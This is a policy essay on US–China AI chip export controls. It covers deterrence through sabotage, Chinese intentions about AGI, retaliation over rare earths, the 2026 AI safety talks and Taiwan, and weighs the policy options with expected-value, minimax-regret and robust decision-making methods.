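If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rivals would stop the leader before it could finish, a lead in AI is worth much less than the argument from a critical window assumes. They support export controls, but mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. The United States and China could share that aim, whereas a denial strategy treats China itself as the danger.

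The main objection is that the sabotage might not work and the threat might not be credible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical of the proposal in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

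A bid for AI dominance is much harder to recognise than a missile launch, because much of a fast takeoff could consist of better algorithms running in existing data centres. A rival might wait for clear evidence and act too late, or act on weak evidence and start a war over a false alarm. More openness about data centres would reduce both risks, but neither government has agreed to it.

Chip controls also make deterrence less stable. If China has a tenth as much compute as the United States, it has much less to lose from mutual sabotage, so it is harder to deter.

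### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has described it as DeepSeek's goal, and Eddie Wu told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's main objective. American laboratories have the same ambition, and these company goals don't show that either government has a national programme to build AGI.

Beijing's conduct supports the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence. It has not included AGI in its AI+ plan or concentrated the country's chips, and it has turned away most of the H200s available to it. The technology analyst Paul Triolo adds in The Cairo Review that the leading Chinese laboratories are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Procurement records weaken that point because they show that PLA units have requested systems built on DeepSeek's models,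 but such requests do not necessarily mean that the PLA directs DeepSeek's research.

Some evidence points the other way. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Beijing sees AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead. She expects Beijing to speed up their development while also writing rules for them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. A secret AGI programme would also leave few public traces.

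Both Lee's evidence and Liao's can be explained without a race to AGI. A government can want useful agents and faster military decisions without believing that one breakthrough will settle the balance of power. From what is publicly known in late 2026, Beijing is competing hard to use AI and make its own chips, but it is not racing to build AGI. That could change quickly, especially if the United States began a crash AGI programme.

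### Retaliation with minerals

China has responded to American pressure with its own export controls, mainly on materials that other countries struggle to get elsewhere. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which goes into some semiconductors. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China also does about 90 per cent of the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for motors and weapons.

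| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens controls on chips, memory and chipmaking equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs on imports from most countries | Restricts exports of seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Widens its rare-earth controls to products with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese content |
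| October–November 2025 | Pauses the ownership rule and cuts tariffs | Pauses the October controls and the December 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to advanced chips | Threatens countermeasures but extends its pauses |

Chip controls caused only part of this escalation. China imposed the December 2024 ban in retaliation for the controls, but its April 2025 rare-earth restrictions followed Trump's tariffs. Its October restrictions came soon after the ownership rule, during a wider trade war.

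Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that the United States lowered its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, partly in return for help against fentanyl. The Washington Examiner's *Trump touted success of Xi meeting, but what did he actually get* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called the pause in the new ownership rule a major loss for national-security hawks. In his view, Xi had shown that China could use rare earths to force changes in American policy. Beijing had enough leverage to stop the new rule, but the older chip controls survived, either because it lacked the leverage to remove them or because it chose not to use its leverage for that purpose.

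Like American leverage over chips, China's leverage over minerals will weaken as its customers find substitutes. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) says all ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use that reliance as leverage. Triolo warns in DigiChina that the United States can't end its dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly or painlessly. China's power to retaliate is therefore probably greatest in the next few years, which is also when people with short timelines most want tougher controls.

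### From the November rule to Miami

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September, when they extended the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The remote-access rule came out on 16 November, three days before their third meeting of the year. China's foreign ministry condemned it as "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

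The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was nevertheless friendly. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI and drug control but announced no breakthrough. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argued that Beijing needs to stop the spiral of export controls. She thought it should hold off on new rare-earth limits because they would destroy the truce.

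On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports to 27 January 2027. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that China's general licensing rules and a separate ban on exports to American military users still apply. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to respond.

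By late November Beijing had not carried out its threat over the chip rule, but it may still do so. The truce ends on 10 January, and the public can comment on the rule until 18 January, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The MATCH Act, the bill to restrict allies' sales of chipmaking machines, could be law by then. Triolo said in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) that Chinese officials would treat any new control as a breach of the Busan agreement and retaliate strongly through rare earths. Their restraint over the November rule suggests that retaliation may be less automatic than he says. Trump and Xi should have a chance to extend the truce at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* dates to 14 and 15 December.

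### AI safety talks with the controls in place

The Cairo Review essay claims that American controls have blocked international cooperation on AI safety and will continue to do so. The talks on AI safety between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 are good evidence for this. Former Biden officials say the Chinese side would not move forward unless the United States lifted the controls. But that November, with the controls still in place, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

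Talks advanced further in September 2026, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI safety in New York and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, attended and said nobody had raised export controls. Kyle Chan attributes the change to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026.

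Anthropic's Mythos model gave the Chinese government another reason to talk with the United States. Lee says Chinese officials first treated the model's hacking ability as hype, then began to worry that American companies would have powerful cyber tools while China's networks remained exposed. That worry gave them an interest in rules on misuse and in a way to communicate during a crisis, regardless of US policy on chips.

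The talks have achieved little so far. According to a Reuters report carried by VOA, the incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November and officials were still relying on direct contact. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese account, in which Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

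### Bargaining with the controls

Some supporters of export controls think Washington can trade them for Chinese concessions. The best example is the Busan agreement, in which each country paused a new restriction in return for the other doing the same. But both restrictions were only weeks old, so this part of the deal mostly returned the two countries to where they had been that summer.

Greer said in September 2026 that the United States had taken all export controls that were national security issues "off the table", which means it can't use them to bargain with China. The critical-window argument makes bargaining even harder, because anyone who believes the controls must last until AGI arrives can't offer to lift them sooner. An offer to lift controls may also achieve little, since China kept out most of the H200s after the United States allowed their sale.

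Rented compute would be a better concession to offer, since Washington could quickly cut it off again if Beijing broke a deal. But China would have more computing power during the deal, which someone who expects AGI in 2027 would find hard to accept.

The talks of 2026 are good evidence that the United States and China can discuss accidents despite export controls, which contradicts the claim that controls prevent safety talks altogether. Controls may still prevent the two governments from agreeing to limit their most capable systems. The talks are much weaker evidence that they could agree to such limits, because none of the 2026 agreements required either country to give up anything important, as a verified slowdown would. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what companies do with them, and controls make that harder by encouraging Chinese laboratories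 to use smuggled chips that they have reason to hide.

### Taiwan

American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. Triolo fears that Beijing might act against the island if it thought those chips were helping American companies get close to AGI. Export controls reduce what China would lose in a war, because if Chinese companies can't buy TSMC's best AI chips, a halt in production would hurt American AI much more than Chinese AI.

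Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argues in the DigiChina forum that Taiwan's economic success is its best defence, because any attempt to decide its future without its agreement would endanger the world economy. He adds that buying H200s would tie China's AI more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan. That is a reason to sell them, though it may also be a reason for Beijing to refuse them. Feifei Hung, another contributor, is less hopeful. She thinks Taiwan is losing options because China is becoming less dependent on foreign chips while Trump treats American protection as negotiable.

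Supporters of controls can reply that a Chinese military with worse AI would find an invasion harder to win. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry, so access to chips alone is unlikely to determine whether China attacks.

Attacking Taiwan would be a slow way to stop an American AI project. American companies would lose future chips but keep the ones they had, which could be enough for a fast takeoff within months. The attack would set the project back more if the decisive system required several more years of chip production. The AI race may therefore endanger Taiwan most if AGI is about three to ten years away, unless enough production has moved to places such as Arizona by then.

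### Near and distant AGI

Suppose, with invented numbers, that race policies add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious conflict between the United States and China. Over *n* years, the added chance is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 3 per cent over three years and 18 per cent over twenty. If AGI arrives in 2046, the two countries will have run that risk for two decades and paid for repeated rounds of tariffs and mineral bans. By then little may remain of the lead that was supposed to justify these costs.

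If AGI is near, the period of risk is shorter but each year is more dangerous, because both governments have stronger reasons to think they are about to win or lose. A yearly risk of 5 per cent adds up to 14 per cent over three years. Export controls are also more likely to give the United States a useful lead if AGI is near, so the danger doesn't by itself make them a mistake.

Short timelines make cooperation on safety more valuable. An AI system that attacked foreign networks by accident could look like a deliberate first strike to a government already afraid of one, and a channel for warnings between the two governments might prevent a war. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, they have about a year or less to get that channel running. With twenty years, they could build trust gradually and recover from a failed summit. Officials who support controls because they expect AGI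 soon therefore have the strongest reason to keep disputes over chips from disrupting safety talks.

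## Choosing a policy without knowing the timeline

Officials have to decide on export controls for chips and chipmaking machines, and on crash programmes, before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters may go on disagreeing until events show who was right. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND report, which the researchers then checked and revised.) Governments therefore need a way to choose policies despite the disagreement.

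### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed one in *Foreign Affairs* that January. Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, sort possible futures by three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged", levelling off for a long time and remaining much better at some tasks than others?
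- Will it be hard or easy for a rival to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using and imitating what already exists?

Two answers to each question make eight worlds.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | Sullivan and Feldman on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as they can be enforced |
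| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | No advice |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Less useful, but may buy time |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | No advice |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Valuable, but should not hinder the spread of American systems abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | No advice |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |
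| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | No advice |

Without superintelligence, the value of export controls depends on how easily China can catch up, which is the only difference between worlds five and seven. Controls keep their value in world five, where catching up is hard, because slowing China preserves an American lead even if AI never becomes more than a very useful technology. They lose most of it in world seven because China can quickly reproduce whatever it can't buy.

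Sullivan and Feldman argue that the difficulty of catching up matters about as much as whether AI plateaus, which is relevant to the Brookings argument for looser controls. On their account, controls could still be useful if AI plateaus, or ineffective even if it reaches superintelligence.

Catching up in AI models is also very different from catching up in chipmaking. China can get close to an American model within months, partly by distillation, but it can't reproduce TSMC's factories or ASML's machines nearly as fast. In world three, Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls would be essentially useless if China had a good supply of its own chips, but could still give the US more time if China was catching up through distillation, theft or the spread of new methods. The evidence from late 2026 fits the second case much better.

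The larger gap in Sullivan and Feldman's advice is that they discuss export controls only for worlds in which China is racing. China does not seem to be racing to build AGI, which suggests we are in one of the other four worlds. There is still a case for controls in those worlds, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, and a ban on chip sales imposed then would take effect too slowly. But controls could also help start the race, and Sullivan and Feldman accept that American policy partly determines which world comes about.

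None of the three questions is about timing. Suppose AI levels off in 2028 and takes off in 2045. The United States would spend seventeen years in one of the bounded worlds and then move into one of the others, and by then its controls might have stopped working.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick a base case, the world they think most likely, and test every major policy against it. Officials should then ask what would limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, such as world one, even if they think those worlds unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by finding out which policies work in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case were wrong. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when a policy helps a great deal in one world and does harm in another.

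### Expected value and regret

The standard way to make that trade is to calculate each policy's expected value. An official multiplies the policy's payoff in each possible future by the probability of that future and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + p₃ × v₃ + …

The calculation needs probabilities, and forecasters disagree greatly about them. Chip policy has all three features of what RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) calls "deep uncertainty": people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them.

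Another rule does without probabilities. The regret of a policy in a given future is the difference between the payoff of the best policy for that future and the payoff of the policy in question:

regret = best available payoff − actual payoff.

Under minimax regret, a rule that RAND takes from the statistician L. J. Savage, a decision-maker chooses the policy whose largest regret across all futures is smallest.

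This example uses invented payoffs to show how the two rules work. Transformative AI may come soon (within five years), in a middle period (five to fifteen years), or late. Washington can deny China both chips and chipmaking equipment, deny it equipment but sell it older chips, or sell freely. The table gives each policy's payoff to the United States, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Soon | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
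|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny everything | 10 (0) | 4 (1) | −4 (6) | 6 |
| Deny equipment, sell older chips | 5 (5) | 5 (0) | 1 (1) | 5 |
| Sell freely | 0 (10) | 1 (4) | 2 (0) | 10 |

Denying everything does harm in the late case because we assume, as in the crossing-time example, that the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. The mixed policy has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best choice by that measure.

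If a lead in AI is slightly more valuable than officials thought, the choice of policy can change even if nobody changes a forecast. For example, if denying everything is worth 12 when AI comes soon, the largest regrets become 6, 7 and 12. Denying everything now has the smallest, so it is chosen.

The stakes also matter for expected value. Let A be the payoff of denying everything if AI comes soon, and p the probability that it does. If the middle case has a 30 per cent chance, the late case has a chance of 0.7 − p. The expected values are then

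deny everything: A × p + 4 × 0.3 − 4 × (0.7 − p) = (A + 4) × p − 1.6

mixed policy: 5 × p + 5 × 0.3 + 1 × (0.7 − p) = 4 × p + 2.2.

Denying everything is better when

p > 3.8 / A.

The chance that AI comes soon has to exceed 38 per cent if A is 10, but only about 32 per cent if A is 12.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who put the chance of white-collar automation before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, would mostly favour denial on these numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about one in five, would not. But an official who gave "soon" a 20 per cent chance would also favour denial if A were above 19. Officials can therefore share a forecast but disagree about chips because they value a lead differently, or agree about chips despite having different forecasts.

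The payoff in the late case matters just as much. If controls hardly speed up Chinese chipmaking, denying everything might score −1 there rather than −4. Its largest regret then falls to 3, so it wins even with A at 10. Under expected value, the probability of "soon" it needs drops from 38 to about 24 per cent. An official might learn more from a good study of how fast Chinese toolmakers would have grown without controls than from another forecast of AGI.

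With these payoffs, selling freely is the best choice under either rule only if the late case is very likely. Under expected value, the probability of the late case must be more than 80 per cent.

### Weaknesses of minimax regret

According to RAND, Savage meant minimax regret as a rule of thumb only for cases where people are vague about the probabilities and all are sure that some policy would keep even the largest loss acceptably small. The second condition may well fail for AI. Someone who fears permanent Chinese domination will not regard the mixed policy's worst case as acceptably small, nor will someone who fears that racing will end in a loss of control regard denial's worst case that way.

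The rule is also easy to manipulate. RAND points out that it gives a view the same importance however many people hold it, and that members of a group can get the result they want by misstating what they believe. In the example, a supporter of denial only has to claim that A is 12. A chip company could reply that the late payoff is −9, which would raise denial's largest regret to 11 and put the mixed policy first again.

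Adding a policy that the rule rejects can still change which policy it selects. Suppose someone adds a policy of denying everything and starting a crash programme, with payoffs of 14, 0 and −10. Its largest regret is 12, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best payoff in the "soon" case from 10 to 14, which raises the mixed policy's largest regret from 5 to 9. Denying everything without a crash programme still has a largest regret of 6, so the rule now selects it over the mixed policy, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

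How one measures regret also matters. RAND describes a relative version, which divides the regret by the best payoff available in that future. Missing $100 matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned $1 million. In the original example, the largest relative regrets are 3 for denying everything, 0.5 for the mixed policy and 1 for selling freely. With A at 12, the mixed policy's figure rises only to 0.58, which is still the lowest. But relative regret gives a small loss in an unimportant future the same weight as a large loss in an important one. The case for controls is that the near future may be far more important than the later one, so absolute regret seems the better measure here.

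Some analysts prefer to plan for the worst. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges Washington to prepare now for hard trade-offs that could arrive this decade. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes despite uncertainty about AGI. This is good advice about preparation, but it doesn't settle chip policy, because officials still have to decide which outcome is worst. In the example, the lowest payoff is −4, which results from denying everything when AI then takes decades to arrive. A government that wanted the best worst-case payoff would choose the mixed policy, whose payoff is never below 1.

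### Testing a policy against many futures

A table with three dates and three policies leaves out nearly everything that makes the decision hard. Robust decision-making, a method that RAND researchers developed for problems with deep uncertainty, uses computers to test policies against thousands of possible futures. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. A robust policy does reasonably well compared with its alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them.

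Applied to chip controls, the method would go roughly like this:

1. Analysts list what they do not know, such as the arrival date, the speed of takeoff, how many chips smugglers get through, how much controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, and whether allies cooperate.
2. A computer combines different values of these into thousands of futures and calculates how each policy does in each one.
3. Analysts search for the futures in which a policy has a large regret, and look for what those futures have in common.
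4. They change the policy so that it does better in those futures, and test it again.

The search for failures is the most useful part. In the invented example, denial fails when AI comes late. A fuller test would probably show that denial fails badly only when AI comes late and the controls have also greatly sped up Chinese chipmaking. Officials would then know to investigate both the likely timing of AI and the controls' effect on Chinese chipmaking.

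RAND's 2003 study applied the method to an even longer-term problem, sustainable development over the twenty-first century. The researchers generated futures with a simplified model of the world economy and environment, and rejected one policy after another until they reached one that set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusted the measures every year to meet them, within a limit on cost. This policy did well in a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the results. The researchers then asked a group standing in for the people affected to imagine surprises, added these to the model, and identified the few futures in which the policy would still fail, so that anyone adopting it would know the risk.

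The method can take probabilities into account. RAND suggests asking how much the assumed probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. With A at 10, an official who gives "soon" a 20 per cent chance would have to nearly double it before denial beat the mixed policy, so the choice of the mixed policy is fairly secure. An official who gives it 40 per cent would choose denial but should be much less confident, because a slightly lower estimate would favour the mixed policy.

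The results may simply reflect which futures the analysts chose to test. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) used a similar approach to study whether a company should publish the weights of a dangerous AI model, keep them, or give defenders early access. He varied 13 uncertain quantities within three sets of ranges, testing 2,048 combinations in each set. Each of the four policies he compared was best in some cases, and how often each one was best depended strongly on the ranges. An advocate of denial could likewise make it win most of the time by testing mostly futures in which AI comes before 2032. The share of futures in which a chip policy wins therefore means little by itself. The kind of future in which it fails is more informative, because other people can judge whether that future is plausible.

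RAND thinks it is safer to include a few impossible futures than to leave out one that might happen. Its study gives an example from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, while another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody in 1893 could have known which to believe. Forecasters in 2026 also disagree, by decades, about AI timelines, so testing a policy against only the forecasts that now seem most convincing could leave out the future that happens.

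*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using robust decision-making for AI policy in general. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends almost the reverse. It argues that anyone proposing a policy should try to write one detailed, plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and that many proposals fail at this stage.

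The two approaches catch different mistakes. Writing a story month by month would quickly expose the delay in a plan to ban chip sales once takeoff begins. But one story can't show whether a policy that works in 2028 would do harm in 2040. A careful government would write the stories first to learn what the model must include, then use the model to simulate thousands of futures.

A robust policy also suits some people's goals better than others. RAND notes that a leader unhappy with the present order may care most about the few futures that offer enormous gains. An American official who wants permanent superiority over China may therefore reject the mixed policy because it gives up half the payoff in the case that matters most to that official. Modelling cannot resolve this disagreement, since it is about goals.

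### Mistakes that officials cannot undo

The US government can't recall a chip once a Chinese company has installed it, which is a reason for caution about selling chips. It also can't dismantle a Chinese chip industry that its export controls helped to create, which is a reason for caution about refusing to sell them.

In his model of publishing weights, Commey applies a one-time penalty to policies that publish them, because nobody can recall copied weights. He also tests cases in which keeping the weights private does lasting damage, for example because someone breaks into the company that holds them. An analysis of chip policy that counted irreversible harm on only one side would be biased in the same way as one that tested only dates that favored its conclusion.

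The sale of a chip in 2026 is irreversible, but the chip will be worth little by the early 2030s. If denying chips to China led it to build a stronger chip industry, that industry would keep improving for decades. Irreversibility therefore counts mainly against selling chips if AI comes soon and against denying them if AI comes late. Chipmaking machines are a harder case because both a mistaken sale and a mistaken refusal have lasting effects.

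Being able to change course can greatly reduce the largest regret. Suppose officials begin with the mixed policy and switch to denying everything when it becomes clear that AI is coming soon. Because they switch a little late, their payoff in that case is 8 instead of 10. Their payoffs in the other cases are 5 and 1, and their largest regret falls from 5 to 2. If they instead begin by denying everything and relax the controls when AI turns out to be far away, half of the harm has already happened. Their payoff in the late case improves only from −4 to −2, and their largest regret falls from 6 to 4.

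On these numbers, starting with the mixed policy is better, but only if a warning comes in time. If officials learn only a few months ahead that transformative AI is coming, a new ban on chip sales will achieve almost nothing and their payoff will still be about 5. Officials who start with denial don't need a warning. They only have to notice that years have passed without transformative AI and be willing to admit they were wrong.

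The −4 in the example may also overstate the lasting harm from keeping the existing chip controls for another year, since much of any speed-up they caused in China has already happened.

### When enormous stakes outweigh any forecast

The condition p > 3.8 / A is awkward because anyone who thinks that losing the race would be bad enough can use it to support the toughest controls, whatever forecasters say about timelines. If A is 1,000, denying everything is the better policy whenever the chance that AI comes soon exceeds about 0.4 per cent. If A is a million, a chance of about four in a million is enough.

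Sarma and colleagues object to the common argument that a government should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. They write that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. They add that the harms of too much caution are easy to overlook because they are spread out and delayed. Some of these harms, such as inventions that researchers never pursued, also can't be counted.

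Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* presents a purer version of the problem. An unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with a reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it is worth more than the money.

Minimax regret makes the problem worse because it ignores probability. In the example, denying everything is the best choice under this rule whenever A is above 11, even if the chance that AI comes soon is one in a billion. RAND lists this sensitivity to unlikely disasters among the rule's faults.

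One possible reply is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, but people can divide a large risk into small ones. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster every day adds up to about 1 per cent over thirty years, so someone who ignored it each morning would be ignoring a serious danger.

A better reply is that the stakes are usually enormous on both sides. If chip controls might prevent permanent Chinese domination, they might also help cause a war over Taiwan or a race in which both countries lose control of their AI. Suppose controls remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of one catastrophe and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of another that is equally bad. The two cancel out, however bad the catastrophes are. An advocate of denial therefore has to show that controls prevent more catastrophe than they cause.

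Enormous stakes also make other precautions more valuable. RAND has proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If a disaster would be bad enough to justify chip controls whatever they cost, it would justify these measures too, and a government with a limited budget would still have to work out which of them reduces the danger most for the money. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend looking for measures that are useful in every scenario. This advice works well for expertise in testing AI systems, which is fairly cheap and useful whenever AGI arrives. It helps less with chip exports, because no export policy works well for every possible arrival date.

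Supporters of controls can also deny that the probability is tiny, and on the arrival date they are right, even by the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. But controls decide the outcome only if several other things are true as well. Suppose AI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving soon, a lead at that point has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, and controls have a 10 per cent chance of making the difference between leading and not leading. The chance that controls secure a permanent advantage is then

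0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004,

or one in 250. Governments reasonably pay to avoid much smaller risks, and engineers design many large dams to survive a flood expected once in 10,000 years. So this isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, and ordinary expected value can handle it. But if the forecast doubled from 40 to 80 per cent, the result would only double to one in 125, and it would change by the same amount if a permanent lead became twice as likely. Officials argue much more about the first number than about the other two, though they know less about those.

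## Sunset clauses, review triggers and sliding thresholds

In the example with invented payoffs, the largest regret was much smaller for officials who could change course than for those who could not. Officials lose that advantage if nobody notices that a forecast has failed, or if the people who notice don't want to admit it. Rule-writers can reduce this risk by building the correction into the rule. They can make the rule expire unless officials renew it (a sunset clause), require officials to reconsider it after a measured event (a review trigger), or let its performance limit rise as chips age (a sliding threshold).

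### Revision without a design

The United States has revised its chip controls often, but mostly without any such plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up the worldwide licensing system in January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the public could comment until 15 May, the day exporters had to start complying with most of the rule. BIS had therefore left itself no time to use the comments before compliance began. Kharon reports that BIS scrapped the rule 48 hours before that date, calling the requirements burdensome. In the meantime, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS issued three guidance documents to help exporters spot diversion and comply with existing controls.

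The replacement took eighteen months. National Law Review reports that demand for chips rose in China's neighbours during the mid-2020s, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. By the time BIS acted, rentals may have supplied a fifth of China's AI compute. The new threshold is also stricter than the old one. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies ship low-volume orders with more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

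None of these changes followed from a new forecast of AI. The rule ended after a change of president, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its successor, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. If the law had required a review once Chinese companies rented more than 10 per cent of their computing power abroad, officials might have faced the question months earlier, though applying that trigger would have required someone to count the chips.

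### What the law already requires

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires several kinds of review but sets few deadlines. The Commerce Department must keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership and report to Congress every year. The act also calls for an efficient way to add and remove controlled items. None of these provisions requires anyone to end a control that has stopped working. The act has no expiry date, and outsiders can't easily force a review because it exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedures and shields its rules from most court challenges.

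One section does include a time-based review trigger. If the United States asks an international export-control group to adopt a control on an emerging technology and the group has not done so within three years, officials may reconsider whether the United States should keep the control on its own. But BIS has mainly used its general powers for AI chips, so the trigger has little effect on them.

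The November 2026 rule adds little to these duties. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) invites public comments but sets no expiry date, review date or standard for removing a country from the list of five that now need licences. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have had Congress declare that the United States "should continue to update its export controls", but such declarations are not binding.

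### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule unless officials act to keep it. An end date can also bring a rule back, if it applies to a suspension. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year its rule on companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026, and the stricter rule would then return unless officials acted.

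If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law in December 2026, its minimum 18-month block on Blackwell sales to China will end around June 2028. That is a month after the date for an automated coder that Kokotajlo's inputs produced in August. BIS could still refuse licences after the block ends, but if the forecast is roughly right, officials would be deciding during a possible takeoff whether to keep blocking sales.

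Sunset clauses usually fail through routine renewal. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a 13 April cut-off date in its rules on chip designers with a 31 December date, at least eight months later. The new rule was due to appear four days before the old deadline.

American export law has a much longer record of this. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date and lapsed for good in August 2001, when Congress did not renew it. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until the 2018 act replaced the old law. Under the emergency law they used, a declared emergency also ends after a year unless the president renews it, and both houses of Congress are supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and neither house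 voted on ending any emergency until 2019.

Sunset clauses have a more mixed record in surveillance law. Sixteen provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, including the one the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed that programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the provision came up for renewal in 2015. The expiry date produced little scrutiny while the programme was secret, but forced a vote once the public knew about it.

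Texas gets more from its sunset law because a commission with its own paid staff reviews about 130 state agencies, each roughly every twelve years, before the legislature decides whether to keep them. By the commission's count, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright. Most survive, often with changes. A small licensing board is easier to abolish than a control on China, so chip controls would be abolished far less often. Still, these cases suggest that an expiry date is much more useful if an independent body has to publish evidence before the vote.

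### Reviews that follow an event

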